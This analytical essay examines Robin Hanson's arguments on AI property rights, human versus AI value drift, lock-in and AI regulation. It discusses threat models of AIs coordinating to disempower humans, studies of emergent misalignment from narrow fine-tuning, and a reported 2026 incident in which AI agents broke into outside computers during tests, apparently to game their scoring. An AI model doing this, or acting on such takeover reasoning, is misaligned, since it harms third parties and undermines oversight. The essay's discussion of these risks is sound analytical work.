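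Grace saw that the deterrent depends on how people divide themselves and others into groups. If humans and AIs are clearly separate groups, AIs can guess without discussion that other AIs will side against humans. They may also regard the theft as a special case that threatens no one else. In that case p might be only 0.1%, and taking the 2% would be worthwhile. She therefore thought humans would be safer living under the same law as a great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures.

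Hanson gives very similar advice in a note he added to his reply to Chalmers. He wants humans and robots to live intermingled and use the same institutions to settle disputes within each group and between them. But when he asked his own students what kind of robots they would like, most preferred weak ones of low status, and they thought a person who became a robot should lose all human privileges. By Grace's reasoning, such a rule would make people unsafe because it draws a line between humans and robots.

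Grace couldn't settle how much of our present safety comes from law and how much from kindness. Nobody robs the elderly as a group, but most people wouldn't want to, so a better test is how societies treat groups that most people would happily rob, such as hated minorities. She thought these minorities usually fare better than they would without law, though she hadn't studied the question closely. She also noted that it is easy to steal from a minority and call it justice.

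### Whether AIs would include humans in their law

AIs can't currently own property or sign contracts, so they have little to lose if the property system collapses. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AIs the private-law rights that companies have, including the right to hold property. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power they need to exist. It suggests extending these rights gradually as trust grows.

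In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi goes further, claiming that people would be safe even if their work were worth nothing. Alaska's private and state property is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would then trust property rights anywhere, and the economy would collapse. By his argument, even AIs that don't like us would leave our property alone, but only if they doubt that they could take it and still trust each other.

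In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AIs could coordinate with each other and leave humans out. They also find it plausible that there would be only one dominant AI, or that several would merge or jointly build a successor. In those cases, nobody might be left who needed the law. A 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, gave another reason for doubt. People value fixed rules partly because they are biased, forget things and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, and advanced AIs may need such help less.

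Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI is far ahead of everyone else, if AIs coordinate almost perfectly, or if they agree to protect only AIs' property. He guesses that the chance of a sudden explosion in AI software is 5–10%, because a system that improves only its own code would run short of chips and fresh data. His argument depends on that chance being low. He also doubts that AIs could coordinate perfectly, since even rational parties hide information and can't always commit to keeping a bargain.

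His historical cases are less comforting than he suggests. Colonists in Tasmania destroyed a society that shared no law with them, and he expects AIs to do something similar only if they arrive suddenly as a separate and much stronger group. But the Cherokee had taken up settled farming and signed treaties with the United States, and the government took their land anyway. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even for the United States, since other tribes then had little reason to trust its offers. If Assadi is right, stronger parties sometimes take from weaker ones even when it isn't in their interest.

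### Institutions that no longer need people's work

Property rights may also weaken without any conspiracy among AIs. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and shop, but also because institutions can't run without them. A government funded by income tax needs citizens who are healthy enough to work and willing to pay. It also needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on their neighbours, and judges and officials, who can soften a harsh law when they apply it.

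If AIs do this work, the government can tax their profits and use them as police. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to one that lives on oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Voting might continue, but a government that ignored the result would have much less to fear. Laws might also become so complicated that no one could use them without an AI's help. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that AI enforcement could give unprecedented power to the humans who control the AIs, in which case those humans would be the threat to other people's property.

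The comparison with retirement has a serious problem. Workers honour pensions partly because they expect to grow old and their parents already have, but AIs won't grow into humans. People could also lose their property without the law breaking down. For instance, a legislature could tax land at a rate that only AI firms can afford, and the courts would enforce it.

The AI researcher Tom Davidson is more sceptical in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. In the discussion under it, he argued that people could have AIs invest for them, and would keep their wealth unless those AIs were badly misaligned. He also asked why property rights would depend on the state more than they do now. Someone replied that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner may starve. That seems right, and it means a single failure of the law could be fatal to people who live on what they own.

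David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin that England's landowners and kings began with nearly all the wealth and power and still lost most of their influence as new wealth grew around them. A reader of Davidson's post objected that kings lost their power mostly through revolutions or the threat of them. The example also gives Hanson some support, because the British royal family is still rich and comfortable, though no longer central. But it lives in a country run by humans, and most of them don't want to use its palaces for anything else.

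Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this milder outcome, in which people stay well off but no longer steer the economy, from a worse one in which they can't afford land, energy or food. Hanson could accept the milder outcome. The worse one can happen without any theft if AIs keep outbidding people for resources, so anyone relying on his argument has to hope that people keep enough land and energy, as well as money.

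The two camps give conflicting advice on AI property. Kulveit and colleagues list limits on what AIs may own among the possible remedies, though they expect such limits to be stopgaps. Assadi wants AIs to own property so that they have a stake in the law. Owning a little might give them that stake without letting them own nearly everything, but their holdings probably wouldn't stay small, since AIs can work day and night and copy themselves.

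### What law leaves out even if it works

Assadi points out that even a paperclip maximizer could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips if rebellion were too risky. With enough AIs like that, most of the galaxy would gradually turn into paperclips, even if the law held for a million years, no one broke a contract, and humans lived well on 1% of the resources within reach.

This would provide for humans in retirement. But Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile is about what fills the future, and by his standards about 99% of the future would be lost. Chalmers made a similar complaint in the passage Hanson was answering. He said that if AIs are neutral about some of our values, we can't expect the world to conform to those values in the long run. Hanson's three reasons for fear don't cover this concern, because all three are about harm to us or our descendants.

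Hanson acknowledges that some people care directly about what others value. He calls this concern "meddling preferences" and expects it to matter much less than peace and prosperity. That is sensible for someone choosing a country, where the neighbours already love their children and go to concerts, but it is less convincing when the neighbours' lives may contain nothing we would recognise as worthwhile.

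A law that protects owners does not automatically protect everyone else. An AI might create conscious minds on its own property and make them suffer. A law could forbid this, but the AIs with the power to enforce it would have to want it, or humans would have to pay them to keep it. Humans with 1% of the resources could pay for some protections of this kind, but probably not for many that were expensive for the AIs.

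Hanson has another answer for people who care about the rest of the future. He says AIs will be our descendants and will carry on much of what we are. But that depends on what the AIs value, which his argument from law was supposed to make unimportant.

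## Whether human and AI values change in the same way

Hanson took up the question of what AIs will value in September 2026, in a week when many people were talking about AIs killing everyone. He already feared that human culture was changing in harmful ways. In his post "AI Vs. Human Value Drift", he argues that anyone who fears change in AIs' values should fear change in human values just as much. In steps, the argument goes like this:

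1. AIs will plausibly dominate the world one day, and people will then be at the mercy of what AIs want.
2. What counts is mid AI values, the middle of the distribution of AI values when each AI is weighted by its power. A few murderous AIs needn't matter, because the others could overrule them.
3. Mid AI values are friendly today. To Hanson, language models seem more law-abiding and more caring about humans than most humans are.
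4. Those values could still drift, because they are spread over many parts of the system and change when the parts change.
5. Human values are spread out in the same way, and culture, which sets most of them, now changes fast.
6. So the process that might make AIs want to kill their ancestors could just as plausibly make humans want to kill theirs.

This is an argument for consistency, which one could satisfy by fearing both kinds of drift or neither. Hanson calls himself a human "doomer", though he opposes AI regulation because he expects governments to do it badly. He also weakens his last step by saying he is less worried about hostility between ancestors and descendants, because evolution robustly discourages it.

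### What today's language models value

Mid AI values are the values found at the midpoint of power when all AIs are ranked from friendliest to most hostile. Suppose 30% of the power belongs to AIs that would make great sacrifices to protect people, 25% to AIs that mildly like people, 35% to indifferent AIs, and 10% to AIs that want people gone. The midpoint then falls among the AIs that mildly like people. If those AIs lost six percentage points of power to the indifferent ones, the midpoint would move to indifference, even though no AI's values had changed.

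Hanson tells readers to ask a model if they doubt that today's models are friendly. Researchers have surveyed models on a large scale, using questionnaires written for people. Many use the World Values Survey, whose latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a study that used a different questionnaire to compare ten models with people in 20 countries. The models generally gave moderate answers that fell between those of different cultures, and they matched the United States best. This gives Hanson some support, since a paperclip maximizer that answered honestly would not resemble any country.

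*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) is less reassuring. It compared models with survey respondents on ten values, such as power and self-direction, and concluded that the models' values differ from human ones. It also found that people fall into five broad types, which are present in every country in different proportions. So a model could be close to a country's average without resembling many of the people there.

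The models' answers also change when researchers reword the questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) raises an older doubt about whether surveys can accurately compare values even between human cultures.

A more serious problem is that a model's answers may be a poor guide to its conduct. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Hanson compares AIs that recently misbehaved to teenagers who go joy-riding or spray graffiti. The comparison is fair in that a joy-rider usually has nothing against the car's owner, and METR, which evaluates AI models, thought the agents in the best-known case were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them. But most joy-riders would say that stealing cars is wrong, so the comparison is also a reason not to rely on what models say when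 asked.

### How far narrow training can shift a model

Experiments support Hanson's claim that a model's values are spread through the system. Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025 researchers reported that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment.

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can make many of its answers on other subjects misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medical advice, finance and sports respectively. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its training subject, eight times each. The medical and sports models gave misaligned answers about 27% of the time, and the finance model about 35%.

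It can also take very little to produce. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that a single rank-1 adapter is enough. Such an adapter changes one of the model's tables of numbers, W, by adding the product of two lists of numbers, u and v:

W′ = W + uvᵀ.

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while u and v together hold only 8,000.

Good values at the start don't seem to protect a model either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models that had learned from different mixtures of text, some of which made them much better behaved. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. So even if Hanson is right that AIs have mid values today, that tells us little about how stable those values are.

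However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to reproduce the effect in twelve openly available models, which found it consistently in only two. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers could produce the effect, but it depended heavily on minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure a model almost immediately, but this depended largely on how long the answers were. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could make the models bad and good again repeatedly.

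That last result fits Hanson's view fairly well. He accepts that people can monitor AIs and correct their values while people remain in control, and using good examples to repair a model that bad examples corrupted is one such correction. The danger he describes comes later, when AIs are too powerful, fast and opaque for anyone to correct.

Human values don't seem to shift so easily. A man who learns to sell bad mortgages may become more cynical, but he doesn't usually start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. No one has run a matched experiment on people, so the comparison is rough. Still, Hanson's argument establishes only that humans and AIs both have values spread over many parts. Two such systems can differ greatly in how much a change to one part disturbs the rest, and his argument also needs humans and AIs to be similar in that respect.

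Researchers disagree about why the effect occurs. One explanation is that the model learned something like a villainous character from its training text, and fine-tuning strengthens it. If so, a model that goes wrong may do so in familiar human ways. That would still be bad for anyone under its power, but it would look more like human wickedness than the arbitrary goals Yudkowsky fears.

### How much human biology fixes

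Hanson has asked many people who fear AI why they don't worry in the same way about human descendants. Most say that niceness is built into human DNA, which changes so slowly that it should protect human values for at least a few centuries. Hanson replies, as he did in his 2025 review, that culture makes humans pliable. He now cites the Aztecs as an example of how alien human values can be.

The Aztecs are a good example because they had brains like ours. An Aztec baby raised in Madrid would presumably have grown up horrified by human sacrifice and untroubled by the Inquisition. A reader who discussed Hanson's 2018 post with Garfinkel gave the less violent example of vegetarianism, which for centuries has been far more common in India than in southern China, although the climate and crops are fairly similar.

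But differences between cultures don't show how much biology holds constant. Adults differ in how many fingers they have mostly because of accidents, yet people have ten fingers because of their genes. In the same way, culture could explain nearly all the differences between the Aztecs and the Spanish, while biology explained why both loved their children and enjoyed music. A Spanish friar wrote down the long speeches of affectionate advice that Aztec parents gave their children.

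Biology also limits how far human values drift, because people are always born with much the same drives. A culture that admires fasting has to teach each new generation to value it, even though everyone is born with hunger. If AIs learn mainly from text that earlier AIs wrote, they may have nothing comparable to limit their drift.

For someone who fears a future without love or music, shared biology is a substantial reason to worry less about human descendants than about AIs. It is much less reassuring about the risk that some generation will want to kill a great many people, since people with ordinary human brains have often wanted that. Hanson's post is mostly about killing, and the Aztecs are a good example for his argument on that subject.

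In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, points out a difference between training an AI and natural selection. Selection favoured creatures that spread their genes, but those creatures had no concept of genetic fitness to care about. A model trained on human writing inherits concepts of goodness and badness, so training can in principle attach its motives to them. He adds that producing reasonably good assistants has not been very hard, and offers this as possible evidence against the claim that AIs will have alien drives, though he says he isn't sure.

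Carlsmith's point narrows the gap between humans and AIs, although a model may still have a concept without caring about it. Garfinkel is still right that AIs need not share our biological biases, but today's developers don't pick a mind at random from all possible minds.

### Whether moral change follows reasons

When Hanson points out how fast human morals have changed, many reply that the change was mostly progress towards moral truth, driven by reason. If they are right, human drift is less frightening because it leads to better values. Hanson doubts this because, he says, no one can point to specific arguments that both caused many recent changes in moral views and would have persuaded our ancestors. He suspects that people think carbon-based brains can track moral truth and silicon can't, and he doesn't see why the material would matter.

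In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether argument changes conduct, using 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Some discussion groups read an article against eating factory-farmed meat, talked about it for fifty minutes and could watch a short film. The others did the same with an article on giving to charity. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus purchases by the 495 students for whom they had receipts.

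Cokelet and Singer, who is well known for his arguments against eating meat, had expected the class to reduce meat purchases substantially, while Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable effect. He had found earlier that ethics professors behave no better than other professors, and that philosophers condemn eating meat more than their colleagues do but report eating about as much.

Schwitzgebel was wrong. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. The reduction seems to have lasted at least several weeks, and came from many students eating a little less meat rather than a few becoming vegetarians.

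A second test in the same study found no effect. The researchers sent students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and in each group 10% of those who used them chose a meal without meat. But only a third of the students used the vouchers, so this test could easily have missed a modest effect.

The same three researchers then tested whether the film had caused the effect. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), they showed it to only about half of the discussion groups and compared the students with others who took none of the classes.

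| Group | Purchases with meat, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Article, discussion and film | 30% | 21% |
| Article and discussion only | 30% | 25% |
| Students not in the classes | 31% | 30% |

The drop without the film only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students in the classes. But the reading and discussion evidently had some effect, because opinions changed at least as much without the film. The share who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 56% among students who didn't see the film, and from 35% to 51% among those who did.

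It is less clear that they did it by giving students reasons. In the first study, a student's opinion about meat predicted her purchases only weakly, with a correlation of −0.13, so opinions accounted for less than 2% of the variation. The effect may also fade. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues in which economics students heard about the effects of meat on the climate and health. Their meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54% but had almost returned to the old level by the end of the year.

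Experiments on charity have had similarly mixed results. Schwitzgebel and McVey (2018) found that a philosophical argument for giving had no detectable effect on donations, while a story about a family rescued from slavery increased them. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, found a stronger argument that worked about as well as an emotional appeal. In *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, people who read one of five promising arguments gave about $1 more, out of a possible $10, than people who read a neutral text.

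However, people were not always persuaded by the features that make an argument sound. In *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (2024), Schwitzgebel reports a test of 90 arguments on about 9,000 people. Arguments that mentioned children raised more money. Arguments that answered objections raised slightly less than the rest ($3.29 against $3.45), though the difference is small and may be due to chance.

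Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, found that people gave more after reading figures about an aid programme's results, but gave about the same amount whether the figures described a highly effective programme or one that barely worked.

Even the modest results on meat may not hold for other methods or in other places. A meta-analysis summarised in *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* found no well-validated way to persuade people to eat fewer animal products. Jan (2025) evaluated that meta-analysis and objected that it had serious flaws, including guesswork about effect sizes, so it should carry little weight against the Riverside experiments.

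These studies show that moral argument sometimes changes what people do, but they don't come close to showing that moral change tracks the truth. The researchers chose meat because most philosophers who write about it already agree that typical North Americans should eat less from factory farms. None of the studies tested whether an equally polished bad argument would have moved students as far. Experiments on Californian students also can't meet Hanson's demand for arguments that would have persuaded our ancestors.

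If argument does drive moral change, AIs may also be open to it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) discusses one kind of argument that might persuade them. Suppose you learn that someone gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers say our values have a similar origin, since natural selection favored them for helping our ancestors reproduce and not for being correct.

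If an AI accepted this about its belief that humans matter more than other beings, it might give up that belief. Dale and Saad point out that even an unsound argument could persuade an AI. So an appeal to reason doesn't clearly separate humans from AIs. Reasoning may even make AIs less predictable, if they follow arguments further than people do.

A better reason to trust human reflection more is that arguments start from what the listener already cares about. The article the students read assumes that suffering is bad. It can persuade a person who has never thought about pigs, but a mind indifferent to suffering would agree with every fact in it and see no reason to stop eating pork. So when arguments change human values, they tend to keep some of our present standards, as Yudkowsky hoped metamorals would. Whether changes in AI values would keep those standards depends on whether AIs have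 them, not on what AIs are made of.

### Whether AI values will change faster

Some people accept that human values drift but still worry more about AIs because AIs could change much sooner. Hanson agrees that the world will probably change faster once AIs dominate it, but he sees "many decades" before that might begin. He says today's AIs are not close to doing most human jobs, and that general-purpose technologies usually take decades to have large effects on the economy.

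Other forecasts made in 2026 give much shorter timelines. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system around October 2032. But experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, using a demanding definition of such AI, gave a median date of 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

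These forecasts are about what AIs will be able to do, while Hanson is talking about how fast the world will change, so they contradict him less directly than they seem to. Electric motors existed for decades before most factory owners rebuilt their factories around them. However, AIs' values could matter before AIs had transformed the whole economy. A few AIs in charge of weapons or computer networks could have a great deal of power while most offices still ran as they do now.

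Hanson added another reply in a note on 15 September. If AIs are worrying only because they would evolve faster, he argued, then ems should be just as worrying, and people who fear AI should want to keep ems from existing until someone can fully enslave them. He seems to expect readers to find this absurd.

There is some reason to worry about ems. At a thousand times human speed, an em society would live through 10,000 years, about as long as people have farmed, in ten calendar years. A retired human would have little time to get used to the changes. Someone who fears this speed could accept the comparison and still reject enslavement as the remedy, perhaps asking for a slower start instead.

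Hanson had already considered in 2018 who should care about speed. He thought faster change makes value drift worse for people with intermediate discount rates, meaning those who care about the future somewhat less the further away it is. Suppose drift would ruin the world in 300 years at the human pace, or in 10 years at the AI pace. Someone who discounts the future by 2% a year gives the first disaster a weight of

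0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

and the second a weight of

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so she minds the second about 350 times as much. Someone who doesn't discount at all minds both equally.

Hanson's view that calendar years don't matter in themselves seems reasonable when applied to distant strangers. But a woman with a young daughter cares about the next 80 years because her daughter will be alive then, and a faster economy won't make those years matter less to her.

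Speed also affects whether anyone can respond. One commenter on the post, who said Hanson had listed them among the AI doomers, was just as gloomy about human culture, for similar reasons. But the commenter expected AIs to disempower people too soon for ordinary cultural drift to matter much, except where AI speeds it up. It is sensible to accept most of Hanson's argument in this way, treating both problems as serious but dealing with the more urgent one first.

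### Whether the middle is what matters

The same commenter found a flaw in the idea that only the middle of the range of AI values matters. AIs that want to wipe out humanity have to succeed only once, while those that want to protect it have to succeed every time. The commenter compared this to wildlife conservation, where campaigners may save a forest from twenty logging companies and still lose it permanently to the twenty-first.

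Small risks add up in such a contest. If a hostile minority has a 0.5% chance each year of doing irreversible harm, the chance that it does so within a century is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

The friendly majority can do much better if it learns from failed attempts. If the yearly chance halves every ten years, the total risk stays below 10% however long the contest lasts. So Hanson's focus on the middle is reasonable where defenders have the advantage and can repair any damage they fail to prevent, as with theft, but it is a poor guide where one attack could kill everyone.

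The commenter noted that the objection also applies to future humans. A small group of people with an engineered virus could also need to succeed only once. The objection therefore counts against Hanson's use of the median but doesn't refute his claim that human and AI values drift in similar ways.

The behaviour of different AIs can be more closely linked than that of different people. Few teenagers joy-ride, but developers run thousands of copies of the same model, and copies in the same situation are likely to do similar things. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the attack, so in that group, at least, taking part was typical while the attack lasted.

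## Whether value change can be stopped, and at what cost

No generation has yet been able to permanently set what its descendants would want. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change that. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think it would allow an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

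They define a feature of the long-term future as locked in at some moment if people could not have known before then how it would turn out, and the range of likely outcomes is much smaller afterwards. Human extinction would count, and so would a moment after which everyone with power holds one of a few sets of values.

### How AI might preserve a set of values

Institutions often drift from their goals because people pass those goals on imperfectly. The nuns of a convent may still have their founder's book of rules after 800 years, but they can't ask her about mobile phones. An emulation of her brain (an "em") could answer, and so could an AGI that shared her outlook.

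Digital copies also needn't decay. Suppose that an institution keeps 21 copies of a file of ten million bits, about the size of a long novel, and that each bit in each copy has a 1% chance of flipping in a century. Once a century, the institution compares the copies and resets each bit to whatever the majority show. It loses a bit only if at least 11 copies flip in the same century, and the chance of that is about

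352,716 × 0.01¹¹ × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁷,

where 352,716 is the number of ways to choose 11 copies from 21. Over ten million bits and a million years, the chance of even one error is about three in a million. The copies have to be far apart, since one fire could otherwise destroy most of them.

The institution also needs staff who act on its goals. Human staff want other things too, such as status and an easy life. AI staff might not, but nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues suspect people could solve this problem with enough time and effort. They think misaligned AIs may end up in charge if people keep building more capable AIs without solving it.

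Even well-made AIs' values might change as they learn, because those values may depend on many habits of thought, as human values seem to. For a difficult decision, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original AI and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also put the question to many AIs with different experiences and follow the majority. Voting removes random errors, as it does for the file, but it fails if all the AIs change in the same direction, for instance because the same argument persuaded them all. A very cautious institution could keep such arguments away from them by halting philosophy, or even technology. Halting technology might eventually be fatal if it stopped the institution from leaving Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

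Finally, the institution has to survive its rivals. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power. It could then build loyal AIs that outnumber everyone else, and watch people closely enough to stop them from building terrible weapons, founding a rival power or leaving to settle empty parts of space. Only powerful aliens or the exhaustion of all resources would be likely to end the institution.

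These claims are about what is possible, and the assumption about power is the most doubtful of them. The methods for preserving values would do little to help an institution that a less scrupulous rival could conquer.

### When competition decides the future instead

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future," in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Farming fed more people per acre, so farmers usually outnumbered the foragers they fought for land. The foragers had to leave, die or start farming, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed. Similarly, companies might keep copying whichever digital minds worked best. If consciousness didn't help these minds work, they might eventually lose it, a possibility Assadi takes from Bostrom. Competition could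 then produce the universe without experience that Yudkowsky imagined.

Assadi thinks an evolutionary future is hard to avoid unless at least one of three conditions is met. A world government could ban practices that people don't want but that help whoever adopts them. Independent powers could agree to refrain from those practices. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors, as the Andaman islanders could keep foraging as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them.

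If competition is certain to win without any of these, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the earlier remedies have failed. Suppose someone gives the three remedies chances of 40%, 30% and 20%. The result is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%. To bring it below 1%, she would have to give each of them a chance of about 78%, or be almost certain of one. Assadi gives no estimate of his own. He also notes that the figure should be lower if extinction or an AI takeover might come first.

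Agreements can work without a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves, since anyone could see a boat in the wrong place. The values of another country's AIs are harder to see. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write disarmament-checking software that looked honest but wasn't. The winning program would identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real nuclear warhead.

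Assadi admits that competition doesn't seem to control everything today. Constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries, and many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. But he thinks this freedom from competition may be temporary. Wealth per person can't grow forever, and if technology stops changing, selection will have more time to find what works best with it.

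Even sufficiently clever AIs might not escape this pressure. An AI that loves opera could compete as hard as one that loves growth, and build its opera houses later, but it would have to make sure that its successors still loved opera. An AI that was content with any successor could skip those checks. Suppose two lineages start at the same size and could each double every 12 months, but one spends an extra month on checks each time. After 50 years, the lineage that skips the checks is about 14 times as large as the other. One sceptic who makes this argument gives at least a 30% chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely.

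How much this matters depends on how much effort the checks take. An AI needs no checks to copy itself exactly, so the difficulty arises only when it builds something new. But an AI that reproduces itself faithfully leaves more descendants like itself, so the sceptic expects selection to favour some stability, though perhaps less than the maximum. Imperfect stability would make it harder to preserve human values, but also harder for a paperclip maximizer to keep its single goal. The sceptic guesses that a future run by AIs whose values change in this way would be about 10% as good as one that humans controlled.

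### The price of a world government

In 2010 Hanson thought that trying to create a world government anytime soon would be riskier than letting values change. Such a government seems necessary because a ban on change has to cover almost everyone. If one country let its AIs' values change while all the others froze theirs, and the new values made its AIs more productive, the others would eventually have to copy it or fall behind. A single ship of dissenters could start the same process in another solar system. Hanson therefore fears that a civilisation determined to keep its values might not settle other stars for a billion years. *AGI and Lock-in* partly supports him, since the dominant institution it describes would have to prevent unauthorised settlement.

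Hanson also fears that a world government would decay. According to Assadi, Hanson points out that animals, legal systems, software and companies all tend to decay with age, and that a government without competitors might do the same. Caplan fears the opposite, that a worldwide tyranny might be very stable. Its subjects would have no better country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind other countries.

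Rot would make a world government a poor way to preserve values. An institution with a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year has an even chance of surviving for about 700 years. For an even chance of surviving a million years, its annual risk would have to be below about one in 1.4 million. If a world government collapsed sooner, values would start drifting again after people had already endured its drawbacks. The AI methods in *AGI and Lock-in* are meant to prevent this decay, but the better they work, the more serious Caplan's fear becomes.

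A world government may also arise without anyone deciding to stop value change. Hanson thinks national elites are merging and could slowly turn into something like a world government. Assadi mentions that very different countries already have similar rules on human cloning. These rules also suggest that governments can sometimes restrain a technology without a single authority above them.

### Whether to slow AI down

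Hanson has given different reasons for opposing AI regulation. In a passage quoted by Reason (2023), he asked why anyone should design controls so early, "before we know much about those failure modes or their usual contexts". By September 2026 he accepted that AI values might drift far from ours, but still opposed regulation because he thought that the world lacked good enough ways to govern and that bad governance does too much harm.

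The earlier reason gets weaker as people learn how AIs fail, but the later one doesn't, because a government can understand a danger and still make it worse. Hanson still needs to argue that regulation would reduce the risk of extinction very little, or that it would create comparable dangers of its own. Showing that governments are clumsy isn't enough, because a wasteful rule that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would probably be worth having.

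In *This Time Is Always Different*, Hanson says he would resist a particular change only if he had concrete reasons to think it would be unusually bad. Although he worries about cultural drift, he sees little prospect of usefully slowing change overall and little point in blocking a few changes at random.

When a reader asked Hanson which changes people had blocked indefinitely, he named nuclear energy. The reader replied that many countries run reactors, and Hanson answered that the potential had been "vastly larger". If he is right, nuclear energy shows what people can lose through caution, but it also shows that many governments can hold back a valuable technology for decades without a world government.

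The researcher Matthew Barnett thinks that an indefinite pause on AI would probably require a worldwide police state. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that regulation might stifle this one field while the rest of society continues as before. Nuclear power is an imperfect precedent for this, since a reactor is much harder to hide than a computer program. The largest AI models also need conspicuous data centres, but a permanent pause would have to hold even as computers became cheaper and methods improved. Barnett's claim is therefore more convincing for a pause of centuries than for one of ten years.

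Nesov, who compared accepting value drift with accepting death, wanted to spend a little of the next billion years studying value drift before allowing much of it. He hopes people could learn to judge particular changes in values by thinking about them before letting them happen. He doesn't think aligning AIs with human values would be enough, because the values of a society of well-aligned AIs would still drift, and faster than ours. He wishes treaties limiting the growth of AI had existed before the steam engine.

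Even a delay of 1,000 years would use up only 0.0001% of a billion years. Allowing drift may also be irreversible. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of many independent groups setting off through space in different directions, after which worldwide coordination might never again be possible. Nesov can therefore argue that letting values change may also lock something in.

The delay looks much worse to a sick man waiting for a cure that AI might find. Someone would also have to enforce it for as long as it lasted, and the people in charge might not want to give up their power. A pause in AI wouldn't stop human values from changing, either. If people studied the problem for 300 years, those who gave the verdict might have values that we would reject. Nesov's argument is strongest for a delay that is long enough to learn something but too short for the values of the people studying the problem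 to change a great deal.

### Variety, futarchy and capitalism

Hanson's remedies for cultural drift are mostly attempts to restart selection between cultures. He distinguishes between fixing a particular trend, changing how cultures evolve and creating better institutions. A government that pays people to have children is trying to fix a particular trend. More cultural variety would change how cultures evolve by strengthening selection between them, as in the model of the two valleys.

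Variety helps only if people let unsuccessful cultures shrink. In the past, cultures often shrank through famine or conquest, which few people would want to bring back. Hanson is still looking for a gentler method. He opens an October post, "Directed Culture Trials" (Hanson 2026), by warning that civilisations may keep rising and falling until we find "new ways to drive adaptation besides mass death and fragmentation".

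One institution he proposes is futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. Notes from his Foresight Institute seminar give the example of a company deciding whether to replace its chief executive. Traders buy and sell its shares in two markets, one that counts only if she stays and one that counts only if she goes. If the price is $50 in the first market and $54 in the second, the company replaces her and cancels the trades in the first. Similarly, Welsh voters could choose the number of Welsh speakers in 2126 as a goal, and markets could forecast that number with and without more Welsh-language schools.

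Traders might not live to see 2126, though they could sell their bets earlier. A deeper problem is that futarchy takes voters' goals as given, whereas Hanson thinks our goals are part of what has gone wrong. If voters want short working hours and small families, futarchy will help them get both. In *Four Culture Fixes*, he proposes committing to measure how much influence today's groups eventually have, through both DNA and culture. But people would first have to want that influence, and many of his readers have told him they don't.

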